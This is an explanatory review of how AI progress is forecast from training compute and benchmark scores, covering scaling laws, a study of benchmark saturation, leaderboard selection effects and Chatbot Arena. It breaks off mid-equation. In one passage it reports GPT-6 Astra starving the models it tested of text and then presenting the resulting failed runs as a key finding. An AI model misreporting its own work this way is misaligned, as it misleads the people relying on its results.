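# Measuring AI capability as a basis for forecasting AI progress

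## Two bases for forecasting AI: compute and measured capability

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate what AI systems will be able to do by a future date, or when they will first be able to do a particular thing. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) defines as the capacity to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. (Language models drafted most of this review for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers directed, checked and revised it.) Other forecasts have narrower targets, such as the year in which an AI system can finish a week-long software project unaided. Forecasters can base either kind on what goes into AI systems, chiefly the computing power that developers use to train them, or on measurements of what the systems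 can do.

Most of those measurements come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. MMLU, a well-known benchmark from 2020, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the percentage of correct answers. According to the RAND review, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and its successor GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. The best score reported on a benchmark up to a given date is the record result, or "state of the art" in the research literature. A series of record results can therefore only rise or stay flat, and it tracks the best systems rather than the typical one.

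### Score, ability and effect

A score is evidence of an ability, but sometimes poor evidence. It can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test's tasks. According to an October 2026 article on the news site EconoTimes, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of abstract puzzle tests, recorded 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness and 99.9% with a different connection called a provider adapter. Scores can also mislead when the test questions were in the model's training data. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most developers neither track nor disclose this overlap. The degree to which a score supports claims about the underlying ability is called its construct validity.

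Even a sound measure of an AI system's ability does not show what the system will change in the world. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, and graded the output as they would an employee's. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

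One small employer's tasks don't represent the whole economy, but the exercise suggests why effects need not grow in proportion to scores. Most of the labor saving comes as scores approach the top. When output is 65% right, a person still has to find and fix the rest, whereas Epoch has partly automated its basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

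A working system also takes time to change the economy. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, employment or security. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so past delays may not predict future ones. Because these stages can be years apart, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 may both be right.

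### Forecasting from compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Forecasters who use compute project how much of it future training will use, relate compute to performance, and then estimate how much a given target would require.

The projection of compute growth is the firmest part of a compute-based forecast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising about 10,000-fold overall. An Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year. For AI models generally since 2010, Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4 times a year, mostly from higher spending. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, and chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.49 times a year since 2023. Together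 these rates imply that compute grows about 5.2 times a year, close to the fivefold estimate.

A forecaster can check the trend against its known causes. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so today's construction sites already show much of the computing power that developers will have in 2028. These causes also give reasons to expect a slowdown. The length of training runs has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, but Epoch AI expects it to reach nine months around 2027, and runs longer than that make no economic sense. Without longer runs, the fivefold annual growth would be closer to 3.6-fold. Chip supply is growing even more slowly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Top developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's total, but Epoch AI pointed out in May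 2026 that once they hold a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on how many chips the world makes.

Small differences in such assumptions compound quickly. Bengio and colleagues give two figures for the growth of training compute by 2030, 125-fold and roughly 3,000-fold. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first takes three years to reach and the second takes five.

To get from compute to performance, forecasters use scaling laws: regular relationships, found by experiment, between the resources that go into a model and its error. Error here usually means how badly the model predicts the next piece of a text. In the standard form, error falls as a power of compute:

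error = a × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers estimate from existing models. On logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line, which is easy to extend. If b were 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by about 11%, whether the increase ran from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. Sarma and colleagues credit Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with documenting these laws for language models and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with refining them. Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but add that it is an empirical regularity and may break down outside the range tested. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) points out that the constants differ for each model family and benchmark, and that researchers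 often estimate them from only three to five models.

The last step needs a compute threshold for AGI. The best-known example is the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, which used estimates of the human brain's computational capacity as the reference point and gave a median date for AGI of around 2050. Later analyses that used newer trend data in such models gave dates around 2030. Sarma and colleagues point out that estimates of the brain's capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and that the model assumes the link between brain-equivalent compute and AGI without demonstrating it.

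The forecast depends heavily on that threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster sets it at 10^30 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run when Epoch AI listed it, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 2,000 times less. If training compute grows fivefold a year, developers would reach the threshold in 4.7 years. If it grows 2.5 times a year, they would need 8.3 years. If the true threshold is 10^33 FLOP, reaching it would take another 4.3 years even at the faster rate. People can measure the growth rate, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the threshold.

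Compute is an appealing basis for forecasting because it drives progress and because investment plans and chip supply give independent grounds for projecting it. Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of compute trends as high, continued scaling laws as medium, and specific timeline predictions as low. The ratings fall as the signals get further from hardware, though they concern how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurate it will prove.

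A forecaster cannot tell from a model's compute, or from its lower error in predicting text, which tasks it can do. The compute needed for a given ability also keeps falling as developers find better methods. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it shrinks by a factor of two to six each year. As a result, a model can outperform one trained with more compute. Each earlier GPT release from OpenAI had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out the same year, yet it did better on a range of benchmarks.

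### The S-curve and the logit

Forecasts that start from measured capability don't need that bridge, but scores are awkward to extrapolate. A percentage cannot rise above 100, so scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows or time passes. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), a study of training by trial and reward, describes a curve that rises slowly at low compute, then steeply, and then levels off.

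A transformation called the logit straightens the simplest S-curve. For a score p, written as a fraction between 0 and 1,

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The quantity inside the logarithm is the odds of success, the share of tasks that the system gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. Take an invented benchmark on which the odds triple every year:

| Year | Score | Odds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
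| 0 | 10% | 1/9 | −2.20 |
| 1 | 25% | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 96% | 27 | 3.30 |

The logit rises by 1.10 every year, while the yearly gain in the score rises from 15 points to 25 and then falls to 6. A forecaster with only the raw scores from years 1 to 3 would see a perfectly straight line and predict 100% for year 4 and an impossible 125% for year 5.

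The logit transformation assumes a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%, but random guessing on four-option questions scores about 25%, and errors in the answer key can make a perfect score unattainable. The transformation also magnifies noise near the ceiling, where the step from 98% to 99% is as large on the logit scale as the step from 50% to 67%.

A more careful fit estimates the floor and the height of the curve along with its slope. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 versions of language models and six benchmarks, using

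score = floor + height × S(a + b × log10 C), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each benchmark needs its own curve linking compute to scores, fitted so that only 2% of models with a given compute should score above it. For 10^24 FLOP, the curves give 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics and 42% on graduate-level science questions. When the curves were fitted to one period's models and checked on the next, the share of models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2% on four of the benchmarks. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve, so the same compute went with higher scores over time. These checks stayed within the range of compute already observed, which is easier than predicting scores beyond it, as a forecaster must.

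The choice of curve matters a good deal beyond that range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a straight line and an S-curve, both drawn against the logarithm of compute, for models in reinforcement learning. Both closely match the scores used for fitting, but their predictions diverge beyond those scores, and which one predicts better varies with the training run and the benchmark. An S-curve fitted to the early, rising part of a series does not establish where the ceiling is, even though the formula always gives a number for it.

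### Five questions for any measure

Compute and benchmark scores thus fail at different points, and no measure is good or bad for all forecasting. Five questions help identify where a given measure fails.

1. Does it give a long series? Epoch AI's record of training compute goes back to 2010. MMLU rose from 43% to 86% in three years, after which many leading models crowded together in the high 80s. A benchmark in that condition is close to saturation, where scores near the ceiling no longer separate the top models.

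2. Does its unit stay constant? One FLOP in 2012 is one FLOP in 2026. A percentage point means different things at different heights of the S-curve, and a new test set-up can shift a score without any change in the model.

3. Does it predict performance beyond the tasks tested? This property is called predictive validity. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a model with 90% on a programming benchmark, which may still be unable to build working software. AI abilities are uneven enough that success on one kind of task is weak evidence about another, unless someone has checked.

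4. Can a forecaster project it forward? A smooth past trend helps, but so does a reason for the trend to go on. For compute the reasons are budgets, factories and power supply. A series of scores offers little besides its own shape, unless the forecaster ties it to compute or to the calendar, and which of those predicts better is a matter for testing.

5. Does it track the target of the forecast? Someone worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks needs to know when a dangerous capability first exists, possibly inside a single company. For a labour ministry the relevant date is when employers start using it, and a measure that serves the first purpose well may be years early for the second.

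## A map of 3,765 benchmarks

Anyone who extrapolates from the record on a single benchmark has to make an assumption about whether such records usually climb steadily, level off or jump. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), by a group based mainly at the Medical University of Vienna, was the largest attempt to find out. It uses results from 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and natural language processing, the branches of AI that deal with images and with text. The benchmarks cover 947 tasks, from classifying photographs to summarising articles. The researchers exported their data in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT appeared, so the map is now dated, but it is still useful because it includes forgotten benchmarks along with the famous ones.

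### The data and the task hierarchy

All the results came from Papers With Code, a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their software and to tables of benchmark scores. Programs extracted some scores from papers, and several thousand volunteers added others by hand.

*A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2021) describes how the same group cleaned up the raw entries. Contributors had entered more than 800 different names for performance measures, including over 60 variants for some measures. Two of the researchers spent several months merging the names and arranging the tasks in a hierarchy, with 16 broad classes at the top and 1,100 classes in all. A task can have two parent classes, so answering questions about a picture, for example, belongs to both language and vision.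 For the later map, the team also had to decide whether a higher or lower value counted as progress on each measure, since accuracy should rise and error should fall. Contributors had entered 87 measures in apparently conflicting ways, and the team resolved those by hand.

Even after cleaning, many series were too short to show a trend. Only 1,935 of the 3,765 benchmarks (51%) had results from three or more different dates. The proportion was almost the same in language (661 of 1,318) and vision (1,274 of 2,447).

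Papers With Code also missed most of the records. To estimate how many, Ott and colleagues picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them, and read a sample of 365. Fourteen of these reported a new record, which implies about 291 record-setting papers among the 7,595. The website had 95 of them, about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, sampling error alone gives a range of about 20% to 54%. The researchers considered the coverage good enough for studying aggregate patterns, and they cite an earlier finding that most of the omitted papers had few citations.

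That is reasonable for counting benchmarks, but less so for judging the shape of a curve. Suppose scores on a benchmark rose from 60% to 75% in four small steps and the website listed only the last. A steady climb would then look like a flat stretch followed by a jump.

### Three shapes of curve

Ott and colleagues start from three patterns visible in the tables. On ImageNet, the best-known test of image classification, the record rose steadily for years. On UCF101, which tests the recognition of human actions in video, it rose early and then hardly moved. On PROTEINS, which tests the classification of molecules represented as networks, it stayed nearly flat for a long time and then rose sharply.

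To see how common each pattern was, the researchers kept only record curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. About one benchmark in six (654) qualified. Many of these use several performance measures, so they yielded 1,079 curves. The researchers then sorted the curves by shape using a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar items.

| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
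|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

The researchers rescaled each curve so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest became 1, and they resampled all the curves to a common length. As a result, a benchmark that levelled off at 40% looks the same as one that levelled off at 99%. The 35% in the middle row is therefore the share of curves that made most of their gains early, not the share that came near a ceiling, despite the term "near-saturation" in the paper's abstract.

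The paper lists three reasons why a record might stop rising. The technology may have stalled, researchers may have lost interest, or scores may have reached the maximum the test allows. Only the last is saturation, a term that a later study of 60 benchmarks defined statistically. The difference matters to forecasters because a stalled technology may start improving again, and scores on a neglected benchmark may jump when someone runs a modern system on it, but a benchmark at its ceiling cannot measure further progress. The number of results below the record offers a partial check. If forty teams have tried and failed to beat a score of 60%, the task is probably hard for current methods, whereas a record that nobody has tried to beat since 2019 is weak evidence about what AI can do.

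The three groups are also less distinct than they look in the table. The analyst chooses the number of cells in a self-organising map beforehand, and the method assigns every curve to a cell, even when none fits well. Ott and colleagues concede that gains on specific tasks usually follow no clearly identifiable pattern.

### Measuring the size of an advance

Sorting curves by shape leaves open how large each advance was. Two points of accuracy may be trivial on one benchmark and a breakthrough on another, and some measures are not percentages at all. Ideally each benchmark would have its own floor, set by a trivially simple program, and its own ceiling, set by expert humans. Ott and colleagues considered this and rejected it as far too expensive for thousands of benchmarks. They took both ends of the scale from the recorded results instead:

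r_i = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record and R_{i−1} the previous one. A, the anchor, is the first result on the benchmark, and M is the latest record. The relative improvement r is the share of all progress so far that came in a single step.

The formula is easy to compute and works for any measure, but each new record lowers the r values of all earlier steps. This happens because the steps on a benchmark add up to M − A, so their r values always sum to 1, and a new record raises M. The example in the table is a benchmark with records of 55%, 60% and 70% that then gets a fourth record of 85%. The last column gives the same gains on the logit scale.

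| Record | Gain in points | r after three records | r after four records | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | – | – | – | – |
| 60% | 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 10 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 85% | 15 | – | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The step from 60% to 70% was two-thirds of all progress when it happened and one-third later, though the step itself had not changed. A gain measured in logits stays the same as later results come in. But calculating logits requires a known floor and ceiling, which the researchers lacked.

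Comparisons between benchmarks are no more reliable. A benchmark whose record went from 97.0% to 97.2% to 97.4% has two steps of 0.5, and so does one whose record went from 20% to 50% to 80%. A benchmark with n records has n − 1 steps, which average 1/(n − 1) whatever the scores were, so the average step is 0.5 with three records and 0.1 with eleven. Young or neglected benchmarks therefore tend to show large advances simply because they have few records.

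This affects one of the paper's historical findings. When Ott and colleagues plotted r for every language task over time, large improvements clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that language systems may have improved sharply in those years, before the benchmarks had saturated. Many researchers would agree that something important happened then, but the field also launched many new language benchmarks in those years, which would look much the same on the plot. A benchmark that started in 2018 had little time to collect more than a few records. The plot also shows only the largest value for each task and month, so a month with more active benchmarks has more chances to produce a high one.

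### How benchmarks start, spread and die out

The same data support a different kind of map, which follows the benchmarks themselves and is on firmer ground, since it needs only counts. For each year, Ott and colleagues put every benchmark into one of four classes:

- new, if its first result appeared that year
- active with a record, if an established benchmark had at least one new best score
- without a record, if it had only lower scores or no results
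- disbanded, if no results appeared from that year onwards

Researchers had set up only a few language benchmarks before 2015. New ones then came quickly, first in question answering, information extraction, text classification and summarisation, and by 2018 and 2019 in many other tasks. In 2020 fewer new ones appeared, and the focus shifted towards inference and reasoning, probably because systems had become good enough to make such tests worthwhile. From 2019 on, many language benchmarks went without a new record, and no type of task stood out among them. Vision benchmarks started earlier, with a first wave around 2013, and researchers were still setting records on some of the oldest vision tasks in 2021. The number of active benchmarks peaked in 2020, at 432 in language and 1,100 in vision.

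The final years of this map are the least reliable. A benchmark counts as disbanded when it has no later results, and benchmarks near the end of the data have had little time to get any. The researchers attribute the 2021 peak in disbanded benchmarks partly to this cut-off. The map also leaves out benchmarks with fewer than three results, including those that failed from the start.

Usage was very uneven. Among datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% in language and 21% in vision accounted for half the papers in their fields. Across all years, the top 10% in language and the top 5% in vision did. To find out how popular datasets differed from the rest, Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that researchers had largely ignored. The median number of papers per dataset was 14 in the popular group and 2 in the other. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their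 own public leaderboard, compared with none of the others, and half had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20%. The popular datasets also served more types of task. Being part of a competition made no measurable difference.

Forty datasets can only suggest causes, and the link with task types may run backwards, since researchers find new uses for a dataset that is already popular. Still, the pattern matters for anyone who relies on records. A score rises partly because AI improves and partly because people choose to work on it, and whoever runs a well-known leaderboard attracts more of that work. (Martínez-Plumed and colleagues studied who does it, on 25 popular benchmarks.)

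A benchmark's popularity also does not necessarily match practical need. In a separate study, members of the Vienna group compared the available medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they wanted from AI. Help with documentation and administrative work was among the most urgent wishes, but no benchmark covered it, so forecasters had no benchmark results from which to extrapolate when AI would relieve doctors of paperwork.

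### Base rates without dates

The base rates for the three shapes are the most useful result for forecasting. Extending a recent trend in a straight line assumes continuous growth, but fewer than half of the well-used benchmarks grew that way. So before looking at any details, a forecaster has reason to give substantial weight to a long plateau or a sudden jump. I'd be wary of the exact percentages, though, because they describe only benchmarks with at least five entries, and several curves may come from one benchmark.

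They also describe finished curves, whereas a forecaster sees only part of one. The chance that a record that has been flat for two years will take off is therefore not 39%, the share that burst among the 378 curves that levelled off and the 241 that burst. The curves that levelled off had usually made large gains first, while those that burst had been flat from near the start, so the two groups did not look alike beforehand. Some of the 378 may also have burst after the data ended. A proper estimate would require measuring, for each year that a record stayed flat, how often a jump came in the next. Ott and colleagues did not calculate this, and it cannot be worked out from their rescaled curves, because a burst after one year looks the same as a burst after seven.

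The bursts are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one series. Ott and colleagues point out that methods move between fields. Convolutional networks, which had driven the advances in image recognition, were later used for text classification, and transformers then spread from language to vision. Someone who watched only the vision benchmarks would have seen no sign that transformers were coming, because the evidence was in another field's results. This is a reason to look at many benchmarks together, and it would be a stronger one if the map had a common scale for the size of an advance. Without that scale, a forecaster can learn from the map that jumps are common, but not how big the next will be or when to expect it.

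The researchers write that their analyses mainly explain the practice of benchmarking "rather than AI capability gain in itself", and that linking scores to real-world effects remains very undeveloped.

### The closure of Papers With Code

Meta shut down Papers With Code, the map's source, in July 2025, so nobody can simply update the map. The site had started in 2018 and joined the AI division of Meta, then called Facebook, in 2019, with assurances that it would remain a "neutral, open and free resource". Its leaderboards have disappeared. The old address now leads to a list of trending papers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page by CodeSOTA, a site that hopes to replace Papers With Code.

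Sources disagree somewhat about how much has been lost. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, write that the historical tables and many links between papers and independent code are not fully recoverable. CodeSOTA points to a frozen archive of the data, and Ott and colleagues deposited their own cleaned version in a public repository. The data up to 2022 are therefore probably preserved well enough for anyone who wants to repeat the analysis, but new results are no longer steadily collected in one place.

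The field had few alternatives to Papers With Code. When Blagec and colleagues looked for other sources in 2021, they found two serious candidates, and both had built on its data. Ott and colleagues had advised the makers of new benchmarks to put their leaderboards directly on the site.

Several people have tried to fill the gap, each with narrower coverage. Hugging Face said that it would continue the work on its own platform, but López-Moreno and colleagues note that it accepts results only for models that are publicly available there. That excludes the closed commercial models that now hold many of the records. In *Reviving Papers with Code*, nielz_r, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, describes a separate revival in which AI agents read papers and build the tables, and he checks the results. When he posted, he had covered only prominent papers, which would leave out most of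 the obscure benchmarks that made the Vienna map informative.

*A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) describes a system that automatically collects results from papers in one field, the analysis of data in the form of networks. The collection showed that researchers often compare new methods with weak versions of older ones. In 57.3% of the papers that used a dataset called Cornell, the best known result for a plain neural network beat every more specialised method in the paper. A record table built only from each paper's own comparisons would have hidden this. But the system can also merge results from different test procedures, and even people find it hard to decide which results are compatible. Merging incompatible results is a serious fault in a record curve, because one high score can set a false record that later systems must beat before the curve moves again.

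### The AI Index, a selective record

The other long-running public record, the AI Index, instead follows a small number of benchmarks that its editors choose. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes it yearly, and the ninth edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), appeared in April. The main chart in its technical chapter, Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), shows eleven benchmarks, starting with ImageNet in 2012 and ending with recent tests of software engineering and computer use.

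The editors put the benchmarks on a common scale by dividing each year's best score by a human baseline. A value of 105% means the best model scored 5% above that baseline. One advantage over the Vienna formula is that a new record does not change earlier values. The chart can also show the year in which a model first matched the human score. By early 2026, the best systems had met or exceeded that score on benchmarks including ImageNet and MMLU, and had reached or approached it on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

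Stanford HAI reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. These figures are not the percentage of tasks solved. The same chapter gives a raw score of about 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model from September 2025. The scale also starts at zero instead of at the score for guessing. GPT-3's 43% on MMLU is 48% of a human score of 90%, but random answers earn 25%, so GPT-3 had covered only 28% of the distance from guessing to the human score.

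The underlying scores come from leaderboards, public repositories and companies. The editors assume that the company figures are accurate, although they report that independent testers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers announced.

For a forecaster, the more important limit is how the benchmarks were selected. Editors choose benchmarks that the field takes seriously, and those attract the most effort and have well-defined answers to score. The dates at which AI passed human scores on them are real, but someone who used those dates to predict progress on an arbitrary task, such as one in a hospital's back office, would probably expect it too soon.

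## Who sets the records: a study of 25 benchmarks

A benchmark record improves only when someone tries to beat it, so the record curve depends partly on who tries and how often. Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues (2021), in *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, studied who reported results on 25 popular benchmarks, including CIFAR-100, a test of image classification, and SQuAD 1.1, a test of answering questions about a text. They linked about 2,000 results from Papers With Code to the papers that reported them, so they could study the researchers and institutions as well as the scores.

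### Which groups raise the record

The study sorts the entrants into communities of linked researchers and institutions. Co-authorship is the standard way to find such links, but it misses some, such as those between papers from the same laboratory with no author in common. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues therefore looked for links beyond co-authorship. They then explored hypotheses about how universities and companies behave in these contests and react to their own results and those of their rivals.

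Communities were more likely to improve a record if they brought universities and companies together, spanned several institutions and persisted. Improving a record was a turning point for many of their members. AI Watch's *AI research* (2021) adds that a community's chances were also better if it included a giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. That publication is a summary from the European Commission, whose Joint Research Centre took part in the study.

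This pattern has several possible explanations. Hybrid groups may build better systems because companies have computing power and engineers, but companies may also seek out academics who are already close to a record. Groups that enter more often also have more chances to set a record, even if they are no more skilled. Under any of these explanations, a record can stop rising because a large company has moved on to something else. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn that their findings apply only to popular benchmarks.

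### Few datasets, few institutions

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention over the available datasets. They used 26,691 papers from 133 research areas, again from Papers With Code, and calculated a Gini coefficient for each area. Economists use this number to describe income inequality. Here it is 0 if papers use all datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one:

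G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

In the formula, xᵢ is the number of times papers use dataset i, n is the number of datasets and x̄ is the average number of uses per dataset. Koch and colleagues multiply the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples.

The median corrected coefficient across research areas was 0.60 in 2020. A hypothetical area with five datasets and 25 papers, each using one dataset, would have that coefficient if 17 papers used the most popular dataset and two used each of the others. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015, after adjusting for the size and age of each area. In the hypothetical area, a rise of that size to 0.60 would increase the most popular dataset's share from 59% of papers to 68%. The trend was weaker in language research.

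In most areas, the majority of papers used datasets made for a different task, even though most areas had created more datasets than they had borrowed. In *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, a 2022 AIhub interview, Koch suggests that researchers may borrow a widely recognised dataset to give a paper legitimacy, even when they know of a more suitable one. About 12 of some 400 institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use, and most of these institutions owed their share to one or two datasets. Koch stresses that the study shows only a risk that this concentration distorts progress, not that it has done so.

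Researchers give some benchmarks much more attention than others, so when records improve faster on one of two datasets in the same area, the reason may be that the dataset is more popular, not that its task is easier.

### How the contest arose

Researchers had good reasons for setting up these contests. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) begins its history around 1960 at Bell Labs, where Highleyman and Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the resulting 1,800 characters on punch cards. Until then, laboratories had tested their own methods on their own data. One method with a reported accuracy of 78.4% reached only 19.6% on the shared characters. Highleyman offered copies to anyone who would pay for reproduction and postage, and warned that a proper standard should be more complete.

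Government funding made benchmarking routine. AI had lost much of its funding in the 1970s because of overhyped projects. In 1986 the American defence research agency DARPA resumed support under a scheme with shared tasks, shared data and numerical scores. A separate government body ran the tests, so funders no longer had to rely on the engineers' own reports of progress. Some researchers began to test their systems every hour.

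In 2006 Netflix, which still rented out DVDs, offered $1 million to anyone who could make its predictions of customers' film ratings 10% more accurate. About 40,000 teams formed, and a public leaderboard showed their standing. The winners reached the target in 2009 with a combination of 104 algorithms. Netflix never used it, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. By then the company had also moved into streaming, and predicting ratings had lost much of its value because what people watched was more useful to Netflix than how they rated films.

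### The best of many attempts

Repeated attempts can raise a record even if nobody gets any better. Suppose that every attempt on a benchmark draws its score independently from a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 2. After N attempts, the expected record is

70 + 2 × e(N)

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

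| Attempts | e(N) | Expected record | Expected number of records set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 73.1 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 75.0 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 76.5 | 7.5 |

The last column counts the first result as a record. The Nth attempt has a one in N chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of records in N attempts is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

A hundred attempts therefore produce a curve with about five entries and a five-point rise, even though ability has not changed. If the attempts come at a steady rate, the curve rises quickly and then flattens. The Vienna group put 35% of its curves in a class with roughly that shape, and repeated attempts may explain part of the pattern. If the total number of attempts grows tenfold every year, the record keeps rising by a point or two a year, and a forecaster could easily mistake this for a trend in ability.

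If the spread in scores comes from luck, the record-holder is no better than the others and should score about 70 on fresh questions. If the systems differ in ability, the record-holder should score about 75 again, and all those attempts have produced a better system, even though the typical system is no better than before.

Because a benchmark has a limited number of questions, a system's score depends partly on luck in which questions it includes. For a system that gets a share p of n questions right, the standard deviation from this luck is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% correct, that is two points on a test of about 525 questions and 0.4 points on MMLU, which has 14,042. The best of 100 equally able systems would therefore gain about one point from luck on MMLU, and probably less, since similar systems tend to miss the same questions. This luck cannot explain the rise on MMLU from 43% to 86%,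 but it could easily explain a record set by two points on a test with a few hundred questions.

Attention also leads to real improvements, because more people working on a problem find more good methods. Extending a record curve means assuming that effort will keep growing as it has. To correct for the number of attempts, a forecaster would also need to count the failures, which developers rarely publish.

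### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, managed to count some of the hidden attempts on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models. Visitors enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their skills, β_A and β_B:

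P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

The method assumes an unbiased sample of contests, but the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private versions in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and that Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

To see what a company could gain from this, the researchers entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily produce a gap this size, but a company could have published the 1069 and withdrawn the 1052. If the margins are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above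 the model's true rating.

Picking the best-scoring version raises the score more when the versions really differ. Two candidates for the final release of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. The paper's simulations of this gain are less convincing, because it reports about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 from twenty in another.

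Companies also received users' questions through the Arena and could train on them. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each got about a fifth of all Arena data. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. A forecaster who saw only the ArenaHard scores would mistake the gain for a large general improvement.

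The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, a competitor with models on the leaderboard, and that they began the study after noticing that the site showed one of those models to users less often than its rivals. The result with the identical copies is hard to attribute to their interests, because any two noisy measurements of the same thing will differ.

### Training for the test task

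Picking the luckiest score leaves the model as it was, whereas training with a test in mind changes it. Training on the actual test questions is cheating, but developers can legitimately add exam-style questions to the training data or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much this matters. They tested 56 base models, which are language models before the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and compared those from before and after November 2023 with the equation

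accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

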